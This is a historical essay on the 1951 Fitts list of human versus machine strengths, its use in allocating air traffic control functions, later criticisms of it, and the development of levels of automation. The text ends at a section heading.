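# Fitts's 1951 list and the origins of allocating functions between humans and machines

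## What did the 1951 report say, and why was it written?

The Fitts list names six things people do better than machines and five things machines do better than people. It comes from *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), a research plan that ten American psychologists wrote with Paul Fitts of Ohio State University as editor. The list became the usual starting point for function allocation, which means deciding which of a system's functions a human performs and which a machine performs. A function is any job the system has to get done, such as working out when an aircraft will arrive or warning that two flight paths cross. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, observe that almost every study of the subject still opens with the 1951 report.

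### The commission

The field behind the report was only a few years old. During the Second World War, pilots and crews made many mistakes that seemed to come from the layout of their equipment. On one flight from Newfoundland to Morocco, a B-29 engineer trying to deal with a faulty engine cut a healthy one because his seat faced the tail and he reached for the control on the wrong side. The Army Air Forces opened a Psychology Branch at Wright Field in July 1945 to study such problems, and Fitts headed it. In *Psychological Research on Equipment Design*, Fitts (1947) wrote that the new field aimed to collect data on what people can and cannot do, so that engineers could fit equipment to its user. The volume dealt largely with dials, plotters and control knobs, but it also named the control of aircraft around an airport as a system worth psychological study, because it depended on so many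 people and their reaction times.

The Air Navigation Development Board, the federal body then planning a new traffic-control system, paid for the 1951 report. It wanted a long-range programme of psychological research to run alongside equipment development. Fitts first discussed the project in December 1949 with Morris Viteles, who chaired the National Research Council's Committee on Aviation Psychology, and Dean Brimhall of the Civil Aeronautics Administration. Full-scale work began in June 1950. The ten psychologists, whom later researchers count among the founders of human factors science, spent the summer visiting control centres and manufacturers, and met for ten days in late August to plan and write. The draft went through three major revisions, with criticism from more than twenty-five other specialists. The final version, dated 14 March 1951, runs to 84 pages and sets out nine research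 objectives. The authors declined to say who wrote which chapter.

Fitts and his co-authors wanted to help engineers decide what equipment to build, as well as how to design its dials and knobs. They reasoned that anyone who decides to build a machine for some operation has usually already decided that a machine can do it better, faster or more reliably than a person. Psychologists could help with that comparison because they knew something about what people can do.

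### How controllers worked in 1950

Bryce Hartman, an assistant on the project, described the existing system in an appendix. A controlled flight began when the pilot filed a proposed plan, for instance through an airport tower or an airline's dispatcher. Someone telephoned the plan to a control centre, where an assistant wrote it down. When the pilot asked for clearance, a controller checked the route against the other flights in his own and neighbouring sectors, often by walking across the room to ask a colleague which altitudes were free. The same intermediaries then relayed the clearance to the pilot.

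The controller wrote the clearance in code on a flight progress strip and placed the strip on a board, in the column for the first point where the pilot had to report. As the aircraft passed each reporting point, the pilot radioed a communications station, the station telephoned the centre, and the controller moved the strip to the next column. Most centres had no direct radio link to pilots, so controllers worked from an estimate of where each aircraft would be in fifteen minutes, which they corrected as reports came in.

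Near the airport, an approach controller took over by radio. The runway was the bottleneck because every aircraft had to use it, and in heavy traffic those waiting to land circled in a "stack", each at a separate altitude. Controllers usually moved only one aircraft at a time between altitudes. Delays occasionally reached several hours.

Hartman also interviewed sixty senior controllers in eleven cities, 35 of them in control centres and 25 in airport towers. All but one of the 35 complained about communication, and they described delays of four minutes in reaching another centre as common. He also asked which of their operations a machine could do as well or better. Eighteen of the 35 named posting flight information, sixteen named calculating and estimating, and only one mentioned collision warnings. They did not think anyone could mechanise planning and decision-making, and almost half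 of the tower staff could name no operation that a machine should take over. The interviews were loose, so the counts show what came to mind, and controllers might have answered differently if Hartman had read out a list. Still, the controllers divided the work between humans and machines much as the psychologists did.

### The eleven statements

Chapter III, seven pages long, takes up the division of work. After sketching four possible control systems and warning that people make poor monitors of automatic equipment, the authors compared the two sides in general terms and summed up the result on page 10. Humans, they concluded, appear to surpass present-day machines in the ability to:

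1. detect small amounts of light or sound;
2. perceive patterns of light or sound;
3. improvise and use flexible procedures;
4. hold very large amounts of information for long periods and bring back the relevant facts when needed;
5. reason inductively;
6. exercise judgement.

Present-day machines appear to surpass humans in the ability to:

1. react quickly to control signals and exert great force smoothly and precisely;
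2. perform repetitive, routine tasks;
3. store information briefly and then erase all of it;
4. reason deductively, which includes computation;
5. handle highly complex operations, in the sense of doing many different things at once.

The machines the authors had in mind were autopilots, dial telephone exchanges and the first automatic computers.

The evidence is strongest for the senses, which psychologists had measured for decades. A person can see a match flare 15 miles away on a dark night, and can make out a black wire a sixteenth of an inch thick against a clear sky from a quarter of a mile away. The ear can almost hear the random collisions of air molecules, and no microphone of the time was as sensitive to very faint sounds. But Fitts and his co-authors noted that engineers can build instruments that respond to wavelengths no human eye or ear can detect.

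They relied on everyday examples for perception. People recognise their own car in any light, from any angle and under any amount of dust, and they recognise triangles of any shape. Psychologists call this stimulus generalisation, and engineers had not produced an instrument that could match it. The resulting advice was to give controllers pictorial or familiar displays so that they could assess a complicated situation quickly.

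The authors considered people more flexible than machines because a machine tries only as many kinds of solution as its designer planned for, whereas people in experiments on complex problems try many. They cited no particular experiment and admitted that psychologists did not yet fully understand this ability. They called judgement "nebulous" and explained it largely through memory. An experienced controller facing a new kind of emergency can draw on similar ones he has seen or heard about. Machines of the time also had memories, but these were poorly suited to this kind of selective recall.

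Two of the statements depend on the distinction between deductive and inductive reasoning. Deductive reasoning, as the authors used the term, works out what follows from given postulates. A computer could examine all the possible deductions, reject the invalid ones and act on the valid ones, but only after someone had built the postulates into it. Inductive reasoning draws a new principle from a mass of observations. In their example, Einstein reached the original idea behind his theory by induction, and many of the later refinements probably came by deduction. They wrote that no one had succeeded in building a machine that reasoned inductively.

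The most exact figures on the machine side concern speed. Even under ideal conditions, a person needs more than a tenth of a second to begin moving a control after a signal. In flight tests that Milton and three colleagues, including Fitts, reported in 1947, the experimenters blindfolded and disoriented pilots, then let them see either the instrument panel or the ground and asked them to level the aircraft. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to start moving the controls when they could see only the instruments, and 1.35 seconds when they could see the ground. The authors wrote that an autopilot would respond much more quickly, but they gave no figure.

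The other machine advantages have less support. Machines make fewer errors in routine work and do not get bored. People have trouble clearing information from short-term memory. It is also hard to be sure that they took it in, so controllers often asked pilots to confirm critical information. On doing several things at once, the authors compared a person under high mental demand to a computer with a single channel. Someone who has practised two activities very thoroughly may seem to combine them but may be switching rapidly between them.

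Nearly all the measurements in the chapter are of people. For the machines, the authors relied on general knowledge of what engineers had and had not built, so each statement compares a fairly well-studied human ability with a rough impression of 1951 technology.

### Three versions of the list

The report gives the comparison three times, in different versions. The body of Chapter III has five headings each for humans and machines. The chapter summary, on page 10, lists six human advantages and five machine advantages, and the summary at the front of the report lists six of each. The table matches the entries by subject because their order varies.

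| | Body of Chapter III | Summary on page 10 | Summary at the front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Sensory functions | Detecting faint light or sound | Detection |
| | Perceptual abilities | Perceiving patterns | Perception |
| | Flexibility | Improvising | Improvisation |
| | Judgement and selective recall | Long-term storage and recall | Long-term storage |
| | (same heading) | Judgement | Memory |
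| | Reasoning | Inductive reasoning | Induction |
| Machines | Speed and power | Speed and force together | Speed; power (two entries) |
| | Routine work | Repetitive, routine tasks | Routinisation |
| | Computation | Deductive reasoning | Deduction |
| | Short-term storage | Brief storage, full erasure | Short-term storage |
| | Simultaneous activities | Many things at once | Simultaneous operations |

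Most of the differences between the front summary and the list on page 10 come from splitting one heading into two. The exception is that the summary has "memory" where page 10 has judgement. The summary already includes long-term storage, which the body of the chapter treats as the same thing as memory, so it counts one ability twice and omits judgement. This looks like an editing slip. It matters a little, because someone who read only the summary would not learn that the authors considered judgement a human strength.

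Later writers settled on the page-10 version, and de Winter and Dodou reprint it as the original. They trace the list's nickname, MABA-MABA ("men are better at, machines are better at"), to a 1970 publication by Rappaport and find that it was used more regularly from the 1980s. Some writers prefer "humans" to "men" and call it HABA-MABA. Both nicknames omit the words "appear" and "present-day", which are in the sentences that introduce the list.

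### What the authors left open

Fitts and his co-authors chose those two words deliberately. Before starting the comparison, they warned that any list of human advantages needed a qualification, because "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". They presented the list as a comparison of humans with the machines of 1951.

The authors also wrote that some of their answers rested on well-established experiments and that others were little better than informed opinion. They had plenty of facts about the senses, but they called their information very sketchy on whether people or machines cope better with overload. Automatic telephone exchanges had broken down completely in disasters, and people with experience of them believed that human switchboard operators would have got at least some calls through, but the authors doubted whether anyone could generalise from that.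 At the end of the comparison, they said that they could state its main points with confidence, but they called them a starting point and said that nobody could work out the best division of labour without much more specific information.

A separate part of Chapter III covers factors in dividing work that the comparison leaves out. One is cost. The authors supposed that for any fixed budget, some mixture of people and machines would be most efficient, and data on human abilities could supply only part of what a planner needed to find it. Another factor is training, and the authors had seen an example on their visits. In most centres, the new flight progress boards put the assistant where he could not see what the controller was doing. Assistants therefore learned little on the job, a problem the older boards had not caused, and the Civil Aeronautics Administration might have to open special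 schools to train controllers. The authors also mentioned the loss of skills that people seldom use, the errors technicians make when maintaining and calibrating automatic equipment, and the short careers of controllers, who thought fifteen years in the job a long time.

None of this appears in the eleven statements. A planner who read only page 10 of the report would learn that machines compute better than people, but not what a computer cost, who would repair it, or whether the controllers beside it could still do the work when it failed.

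The authors asked for the missing evidence in the first of their nine research objectives, which called for studies of the relative abilities of people and machines to perform critical functions in air traffic control. It puts three questions to researchers:

- How well do people perform a given traffic-control task, and how much do individuals differ?
- Does the task demand unusual ability or long training?
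- How can anyone measure human performance in terms that allow a meaningful comparison with a particular machine?

The last of these is the hardest, and the list depends on it. "Better" is clear only when humans and machines do the same task and someone scores them on the same scale, and the eleven statements name neither a task nor a scale. The authors acknowledged that engineers had few rules for making such decisions. They thought researchers could find some answers in existing records and data from routine operations, but that others would require extensive experiments. To test the idea about overload, for example, they suggested studying how dial telephone systems had performed during wartime, floods and partial power failures.

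Viteles reported in his foreword on an informal survey of ten people who had helped to prepare or review the report. The areas they rated most urgent were visual displays, the information that pilots and controllers need, the human capacity to handle information, and the use of findings that psychologists already had. The comparison of people with machines was not among them. The chapter on displays fills seventeen pages, and the authors wrote that its length showed how much weight they gave the subject.

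## Can comparing humans with machines decide who does what?

The simplest way to use the eleven statements is the comparison rule, which gives each function to whichever performs it better, the human or the machine. Chapter III of the 1951 report never states this rule, but many later engineers read the list that way, and most objections to the list are objections to the rule. The systems engineer William Rouse called it comparison allocation, and Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes two other strategies from Rouse's classification. In leftover allocation, designers automate everything they can and people do what remains. In economic allocation, a machine takes over a function only if it costs less than paying someone to do it.

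A planner who follows the comparison rule splits a job into functions, judges how well a person and a machine would perform each one, and picks the better performer. As Price pointed out in 1985, this gives no answer when both would do equally well or neither would do well enough. A less obvious weakness shows up in one of the systems that the 1951 report considered.

### A human standing by for emergencies

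In this system, automatic equipment would control the traffic while people watched it and stood ready to take over. Fitts and his co-authors thought people might always have to be on hand, since tubes burn out, relays need replacing and wires deteriorate. The table applies the comparison rule to the main functions.

| Function | Relevant statement in the list | Who gets it under the rule |
|---|---|---|
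| Estimating when each aircraft will arrive | Machines are better at deduction and computation | Machine |
| Keeping track of every flight at once | Machines are better at doing many things at once | Machine |
| Issuing routine clearances | Machines are better at repetitive tasks | Machine |
| Noticing that the equipment has failed | None covers this directly | Unclear |
| Directing traffic after an unforeseen failure | Humans are better at improvising and exercising judgement | Human |

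The controller probably could not do the job in the last row, although the division looks sensible. The authors wrote that people become bored and inattentive, and sometimes fall asleep, in tasks with long periods of inactivity, citing work that Mackworth published in 1949 and 1950. Bainbridge (1983) later drew on the same research in *Ironies of Automation* and concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

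An alarm could get the controller's attention, but the authors doubted that this would be enough. To make intelligent decisions in an emergency, a controller has to understand the traffic at that moment and for a short time before it, and a controller who was idle until the alarm sounded lacks that understanding.

Bainbridge described the same difficulty in industrial plants. An experienced operator remembers predictions and decisions about the process, which are more useful than raw readings but take time to build up. Operators who control a plant by hand may come in 15 to 30 minutes before they take over, to get a feel for what it is doing. An operator who has to step in suddenly has no such preparation. Manual skill also fades without practice, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring may make the process swing around its target, as a beginner would. Something has usually gone wrong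 when an operator has to take over, so the work calls for more skill than normal.

The comparison rule scores each function separately, so it works only if a person's performance of one function does not depend on who performs the others. For example, a planner gives emergencies to the air traffic controller because experienced controllers improvise well, but they have shown this while directing traffic themselves. Once a machine directs the traffic, the same people will improvise less well.

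A longer list would not solve the problem. Suppose it had a twelfth statement, that machines are better at watching for rare failures. That would settle the unclear row in the table by assigning the watching to a machine, but the controller would still have to take over without knowing where the aircraft were.

### The report's own recommendation

Fitts and his co-authors concluded that, as a rule, machines should monitor people. Their model was the railway, where people kept the trains moving and automatic equipment did most of the watching for collisions. For air traffic, they proposed equipment that would prevent anyone from breaking a basic safety rule, such as the rule against assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Controllers could go on directing the traffic, so they would know the situation when something failed.

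The authors also wanted the human's work to be active and interesting. They had no simple rules for making it interesting but thought psychologists already knew a good deal about how to do so. They argued that activity keeps people alert and informed, and helps them learn and stay proficient. For example, they said, a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some skill in manual control, and one who routinely uses automatic landing equipment may get worse at landing by hand. Both would then need special training for emergencies.

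This advice conflicts with the comparison rule because it can mean leaving people some routine work that a machine would do better, to prepare them for what the machine cannot do. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Where that was not feasible, she wanted them to practise on a simulator. She thought that the most successful automatic systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

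The authors were less certain about monitoring than their recommendation suggests. They acknowledged that people already monitored electrical substations, and that in special cases people might be more dependable monitors than machines. Their research proposals treated the idea that people cannot efficiently monitor automatic equipment as a hypothesis to test, perhaps by surveying power plants and military lookout posts. In his foreword, Viteles wrote that readers might question whether people are such poor monitors, and that research could settle the matter. If controllers could stay alert while a machine did the work, they might also keep up with the traffic, and the main argument left against having them stand by would be their loss of skill.

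### Too general, soon out of date and without numbers

Alphonse Chapanis, one of the report's ten authors, later became a critic of the list. De Winter and Dodou cite a 1965 paper of his among the sources for the criticisms that the list is outdated, because machines have overtaken people in more functions, and that it omits factors such as safety, cost and job satisfaction. According to Inagaki, Price objected that the list was too general and not quantitative. The engineer Thomas Sheridan made a similar point in 2002, writing that a planner needs data for the particular context to use the list, and that such data mostly do not exist.

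In the traffic example, a planner would want to know how often a controller handling a dozen aircraft overlooks a conflict, and how often a particular computer does. The list has only the general statement that machines are better at doing many things at once.

De Winter and Dodou reply that more exact models apply to fewer cases. They describe one by Wu and colleagues (2008) for timing the messages a car displays to its driver. It estimates the driver's mental workload from age, speed and the curve of the road, then calculates how long to delay each message. The estimate is precise, but de Winter and Dodou doubt that it would hold on a real road, where much else affects the driver. They are probably right that precision limits where a model applies, but someone designing a single system needs figures for that system and gains little from a list that applies roughly to all systems.

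Price had already helped to develop an alternative. Pulliam, Price and colleagues (1983), in *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions*, proposed a sequence of questions for the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The designer asks whether automation is mandatory for a function and whether it is technically feasible, then asks the same about human performance. If both remain possible, the designer considers which is preferable. A second round of questions tests the provisional answer:

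- Can people meet the performance requirements?
- Is the cost acceptable?
- Do operators have enough support for the thinking they must do?
- Is their job satisfying?

The method still compares how well humans and machines would perform, but only as one consideration among several. Pulliam and colleagues called allocation "an intractable problem" that gets harder as systems become more complex. They promised only that designers who followed the steps would consider it in an orderly way.

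Staff of the same commission have since reviewed the field in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). They call the list a useful baseline but find that it gave designers no systematic way to divide the functions of a complex system. They think comparing humans with machines may have no role in future decisions, because more and more tasks suit either one.

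### Complementary or comparable?

About ten years after the report, Swain and Wohl reviewed the allocation of functions in automatic test equipment and concluded that nobody had an adequate systematic method for it. Nehemiah Jordan began a 1963 paper with their conclusion and asked why so much work had failed. He argued that humans and machines are complementary and that comparing them was a mistake. In a passage that de Winter and Dodou quote, he reasoned that a machine can replace a person to the extent that the two are comparable.

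Fitts had written something similar the year before, in a 1962 paper that De Winter and Dodou also quote. He argued that anyone who understands how a person performs a function has a mathematical model of it, and should be able to build a device or program a computer that performs it at least as well. If nobody can build the machine, he argued, that shows only how much psychologists still have to learn. He also wrote that he had fallen into "the trap of trying to make a list", and he called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

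Jordan's argument is weaker than Fitts's. A researcher can time a controller and a computer on the same set of arrival estimates without knowing how the controller makes them. If the controller does better, an engineer cannot learn from that result how to build a better computer. So people can be comparable with machines without being replaceable by them. Fitts assumed much more, that we fully understand how people perform the function, and his conclusion is more plausible. But it concerns what engineers might build one day, and a planner in 1951 had to choose among the machines that existed then.

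De Winter and Dodou answer the argument differently, pointing out that the list includes human abilities, such as inductive reasoning, that nobody could describe in mechanical terms. This does not really help, because Fitts later saw the lack of a machine that reasoned inductively as only a gap in knowledge, which research might close.

Jordan wrote that the facts in all existing versions of the list were correct. According to Inagaki, Sheridan took Jordan's lesson to be that designers should drop the comparison and keep the facts about what people and machines each do best. This is hard to do completely, since "best" is itself a comparison. But the change of emphasis helps in the traffic example. Someone who thinks of the controller and the computer as complementary will ask what each needs from the other, and will soon notice that the controller needs an up-to-date picture of the traffic.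 De Winter and Dodou seem right to object that theories of complementarity do not tell a designer whether to automate a given function, and that researchers can hardly test them.

### The substitution assumption

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, rejected the whole approach. They attacked the substitution assumption, the idea that a machine can take over a function without changing the rest of the work. They argued that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so designers cannot improve how people and machines work together by dividing up existing functions. Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask instead how to make people and machines "get along together."

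Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) restate the objection in *The ironies of 'human factors'*. They write that one part can replace another only if the parts of the system do not interact and do not wear appreciably. They also describe a study by Cook and Woods of operating-room teams who had new equipment for monitoring patients on cardiopulmonary bypass, in which a machine does the work of the heart and lungs. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, the teams had to reconfigure the display before every operation. Technicians connected the cables, labelled each channel, set the sensors to zero and chose which channels to show. The staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although they had to set it up each time. A list of what the teams did before the equipment arrived would not have included this work.

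The objection defeats the comparison rule, at least wherever functions depend on one another, as they do in the traffic example. It is less fair to the 1951 report, which had warned about emergency takeover and the loss of skills. Hollnagel and Dekker portray Fitts as a man who wanted to improve the worker. They twice attribute to him a sentence complaining that people had perfected machines and tools but had hardly tried to improve the worker. That sentence comes from an early nineteenth-century mechanics textbook by Dupin. Viteles quoted it in the report's foreword as an example of an outlook that psychologists had begun to abandon. He wrote that the newer principle was that "machines should be made for men".

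Gavan Lintern objected to Dekker and his colleagues on practical grounds. De Winter and Dodou report his view that nobody who wants to work with engineers can seriously give up on function allocation. Engineers still have to decide what to automate, including whether to buy a computer and which calculations it will do, before anyone can ask how a controller and the computer will work together. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine*, also considers role allocation critical to designing an effective system, although she sees little progress on it in more than sixty years.

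Dekker and Woods could accept Lintern's point that someone must choose and still deny that the better performer should always get the job. But the point does show that their question cannot replace the older one of who does what. A designer might divide the tasks provisionally, work out how that would change people's jobs, and then revise the division.

### The list as a theory

De Winter and Dodou defend the list by giving it a different purpose. They treat it as a scientific theory that explains or predicts how designers have divided work, and do not think that engineers should use it to make decisions. They judge it by six criteria that researchers use for models in cognitive science:

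- Are its assumptions plausible?
- Does its explanation fit what is already known?
- Is it understandable?
- Is it simple?
- Does it describe the observed data well?
- Does it predict new cases?

They argue that the list meets all six, though they concede that some of the eleven statements may no longer be valid.

De Winter and Dodou's evidence that the list describes real systems comes mostly from other researchers' general accounts. Hollnagel and Cacciabue observed in 1999 that machines usually collect data and run automatic controls, while operators diagnose, plan and decide. Sheridan and Verplank had noted in 1978 that designers automate the most routine tasks in particular. These accounts resemble the list, but de Winter and Dodou did not sample systems and count how often the list correctly predicted the division of work.

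Leftover allocation would produce much the same pattern. Routine work is usually easier to automate, so designers who automated whatever they could would leave people with diagnosis and planning. Bainbridge thought this often happened, leaving operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not think how to automate. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need cases where a machine can do a job but does it worse than a person. Designers who follow the comparison rule will leave such jobs to people, while designers who automate everything they can will give them to machines. De Winter and Dodou make the theory harder to test by counting cost as part of performance, because a cheap machine that does poor work could then count as the better performer.

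Their defence answers some of the complaints about generality. A theory can leave out job satisfaction and still predict what designers do, if designers give it little thought. But Jordan, Price, and Dekker and Woods were concerned with how designers should divide work, and an accurate description of past practice does little to answer that question. For example, an automatic system with a human standing by fits the theory well, but Fitts and his co-authors warned against that arrangement.

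The 1951 authors, like the critics, wanted to guide decisions. Even de Winter and Dodou go beyond description when they express the main regularity in the list as "if the machine surpasses the human, the function must be automated", which is half of the comparison rule.

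## How did a two-way division lead to levels of automation?

The comparison rule gives each function wholly to a person or wholly to a machine. The usual alternative is a scale of levels of automation, which grades how much of a task, or of the authority over it, the machine holds. Most writers date the idea to 1978, but Chapter III of the 1951 report opens with a short scale of its own. Before comparing humans with machines, Fitts and his co-authors described four possible control systems, which differ in how much people take part:

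1. **Fully automatic control.** Nobody operates the system, and psychologists study only how people produce and maintain the equipment.
2. **Automatic control with human monitoring.** People watch, maintain and calibrate the machines, and take over in an emergency.
3. **Semi-automatic control with humans in critical functions.** Machines do most of the work, while people reason, plan and decide.
4. **Human control with better equipment.** People size up the traffic and issue directions, with better displays, communication links and computers than controllers had in 1950.

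The authors described the four systems to illustrate the range of possibilities and did not consider all four equally feasible or desirable. The eleven statements comparing people and machines come afterwards, as an aid to choosing among the systems. According to the summary at the front of the report, engineers could build an automatic system with people mainly as monitors, or they could leave the main responsibility with people and give them better equipment. The authors offered the comparison to help forecast which direction would be more profitable.

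### What the list cannot express

A planner using the list can write "human" or "machine" beside a function, but neither word fits when both work on it together. In an example from the 1951 report, a pilot landing on instruments has to keep checking his course against his heading and deciding how to steer. To lighten this load, the report suggested an airborne computer of the "Zero Reader" type. The computer continuously calculated how far to bank or pitch the aircraft to stay on the approach path, and the pilot made each correction. A planner could list calculating and steering as separate functions, but the comparison rule would then assign both to the machine and leave the pilot with nothing to do, because the list rates machines as better at computing and at moving controls quickly and smoothly.

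The list also suits only static allocation, in which designers fix the division of functions in advance. Rouse argued from the late 1970s for dynamic allocation, in which the division can change while the system is running. He reasoned that people and computers can increasingly do the same tasks, so the better choice at any moment may depend on which of them is free. For example, a controller might check flight plans for conflicts in a quiet hour, and the computer might take over some of the checking in a rush. Rouse expected dynamic allocation to use both more fully, even out the human's workload and keep the human better informed about the whole system. Knee and Schryver, of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, likewise thought that traditional allocation could not cope with more dynamic systems, in which a computer shares responsibility with the operator.

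Dynamic allocation raises the question of who decides when control moves. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, distinguishes adaptive automation, which changes by itself in response to a measurement such as traffic density, from adaptable automation, which changes only when a person resets it. Adaptive automation could relieve an overloaded controller without waiting for a request. But Sheridan notes that it is hard to measure workload quickly and reliably, or to know how long the automation should wait before taking control. He describes nearly all aviation automation at the time as adaptable.

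### Sharing and trading control

Most later scales build on ten levels of automation that came from research on undersea work. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely operate underwater vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. Commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at an alarming rate, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could do varied jobs on the seabed by itself. Sheridan and his colleagues therefore favoured supervisory control, in which a human instructs and watches a machine that acts on its own for limited periods.

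In the same year Sheridan, Verplank and their colleague Brooks distinguished between sharing control and trading it. A human and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, as the pilot and the Zero Reader did. The computer may make the person's work easier or extend what the person can do. They trade control when one hands a task over to the other completely, as when a pilot switches on an autopilot. When they trade, the computer may replace the person or stand by in case the person fails. This second role is close to the 1951 authors' recommendation that machines monitor people.

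Brooks was building a remotely controlled arm called SUPERMAN for his thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One example program removed a nut from a bolt. The operator guided the arm to the nut and pressed a button. The computer closed the gripper, turned it 180 degrees and pulled. If the arm met more than a set amount of resistance, the nut was still on the bolt, so the computer released it, went back and turned it again. Once the nut came free, the computer put it in a box, moved the arm back to where the operator had left it and returned control.

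The operator could also take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick. By then the arm might have moved while the stick had not, so the system had to correct the mismatch before manual control could resume.

### Ten levels for one decision

The 1978 scale originally filled a three-page table. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) point out in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that the table's title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Each level therefore describes one decision, whereas each of the four 1951 systems describes all of traffic control. Sheridan and Verplank divided the decision into parts (finding the options, choosing one, approving it, starting the action and reporting it) and varied who did each part.

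| Level | Finds options | Chooses | Human approval | Starts the action | Report to the human afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human | Human | Not needed | Human | Not needed |
| 2 | Computer | Human | Not needed | Human | Not needed |
| 3 | Computer | Human, after a suggestion from the computer | Not needed | Human | Not needed |
| 4 | Computer | Computer | Required | Human | Not needed |
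| 5 | Computer | Computer | Required | Computer | Not needed |
| 6 | Computer | Computer | Human has time to stop it | Computer | Not needed |
| 7 | Computer | Computer | None | Computer | Always |
| 8 | Computer | Computer | None | Computer | If the human asks |
| 9 | Computer | Computer | None | Computer | If the computer's program calls for it |
| 10 | Computer | Computer, including whether to act at all | None | Computer | If the computer's program calls for it |

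The biggest change comes between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the machine acts only if the human agrees, while at level 6 it acts unless the human objects. The last four levels differ mainly in what the human finds out afterwards.

Later versions of the scale differ. At level 1 of the original, a machine still carries out what the human has decided, which makes sense for an undersea arm that a person cannot move by hand. PetroWiki, the online encyclopedia of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, keeps this feature. In the shorter version that most writers now reprint, the computer gives no help at level 1. At level 3 of that version, the computer narrows the options to a few, whereas in the original it suggests one. Sheridan himself used nine levels in 2014. "Level 3" can therefore mean different things depending on the version.

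### Choosing a landing order

Fitts and his co-authors named the order in which aircraft land as one of the basic decisions in traffic control. Suppose that aircraft A, B and C could reach the runway at 12:00, 12:01 and 12:02, and that landings have to be at least two minutes apart. If they land in the order A, B, C, then B waits one minute and C waits two, a total of three. If they land in the order A, C, B, only B waits, and the total is still three minutes. The other four possible orders result in a total wait of six or nine minutes.

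The computer knows the arrival times, but it does not know that the pilot of C has just radioed to say he is short of fuel. The 1951 authors gave remaining fuel as an example of something a pilot knows at first hand. The controller's part in the decision depends on the level:

- **Level 2:** The computer lists all six orders with their delays. The controller sees that two are equally quick, picks A, C, B because of the fuel, and issues the clearances.
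- **Level 4:** The computer selects A, B, C, keeping to the order of arrival because the delays are equal. The controller can refuse, but has to find the alternative without a list.
- **Level 6:** The computer selects A, B, C and will send the clearances in twenty seconds. The controller has that long to notice the plan, remember the fuel and stop it.
- **Level 7:** The computer sends the clearances and then informs the controller, who can now change the order only by redirecting aircraft that are already following instructions.

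The Fitts list would help a planner see that the computer should calculate the delays and that the controller may be needed to judge an unusual problem. But it would not show who has the final say or how much time the controller needs. The levels make those choices explicit, although the planner still has to make them. In 2014 Sheridan wrote that decision tools at levels 2 to 5 were appearing at controllers' workstations.

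### Separate levels for four stages

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens revised the approach in 2000. They divided information processing into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. A designer could then choose a different level of automation for each stage. In the landing example, radar might collect the aircraft's positions automatically and a computer might predict their arrival times, while the controller chose the order and read out the clearances by radio. This system would be highly automated in the first two stages and hardly at all in the last two, a difference that could not be shown with a single number.

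They proposed that designers first judge a combination of levels by its effects on people, such as their workload, their awareness of the situation and the loss of their skills. Designers would then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be. Many of these concerns were already in the 1951 report, though not in its list. As in the older method, the designer again splits a job into functions and considers each in turn, but now chooses a degree of automation for each function and judges the choice mainly by how the human will perform in the resulting system.

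### Did the levels come from Fitts?

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, credit Fitts and his 1951 co-authors with introducing both the list and levels of automation. The four control systems partly support this claim because they form an ordered scale from full automation to human control. Fitts and his co-authors published them 27 years before Sheridan and Verplank's table. The idea that automation is not all or nothing was thus already in print in 1951, although PetroWiki describes Sheridan and Verplank as among the first to publish it.

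The report's fourth chapter also roughly divides a decision into stages. The authors wrote that to decide on a landing order, someone must gather the necessary information, commit to a course of action and communicate the decision to others. These steps resemble the stages of the 2000 model. However, the authors said they had borrowed their analysis from communication theory, which was popular with psychologists at the time, so later researchers could have reached a similar division without reading the report.

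Jamieson and Skraaning cite nothing from the 1978 report to show that it drew on Fitts. The report's abstract describes a study of undersea vehicles and does not mention him, though abstracts rarely name earlier work. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020), an essay on the field's history from 1940 to 1985, is more telling. It names Fitts among the leaders of the first phase, when researchers worked mainly on displays, controls and workplaces. The second phase brought mathematical models from control and communication theory, and in the third computers began to aid decisions. Sheridan presents supervisory control as the product of all three phases. On this account Fitts helped to found the field, but Sheridan does not trace supervisory control to the list.

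In 1958 James Bright of Harvard Business School, working outside psychology, had already published a scale of seventeen levels of factory mechanisation. It began with work by hand and rose through powered tools to machines that measured their own output, corrected it and finally anticipated the adjustments they would need. Bright was comparing production machinery, not dividing decisions between a person and a computer. His scale shows that an engineer in the 1970s could have met a graded scale without reading Fitts, though it does not prove that Sheridan and Verplank borrowed from him.

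The influence is easier to document later, when researchers presented levels as a reaction to the two-way division. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber wrote that researchers had traditionally assigned each task to either the human or the machine. They contrasted this with intermediate levels, which others had proposed more recently to keep the operator involved. Sheridan began his 2014 article with the Fitts list, called it well out of date, and argued that whether to keep people in control is "not a binary choice", but he did not say that the list had led him to the levels.

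Later researchers argued against the two-way division, but the 1951 report had anticipated their alternative. No one has proven that the ten levels of automation came from the report, and the problems of controlling an undersea arm are enough to explain them.

### The objection from interdependence

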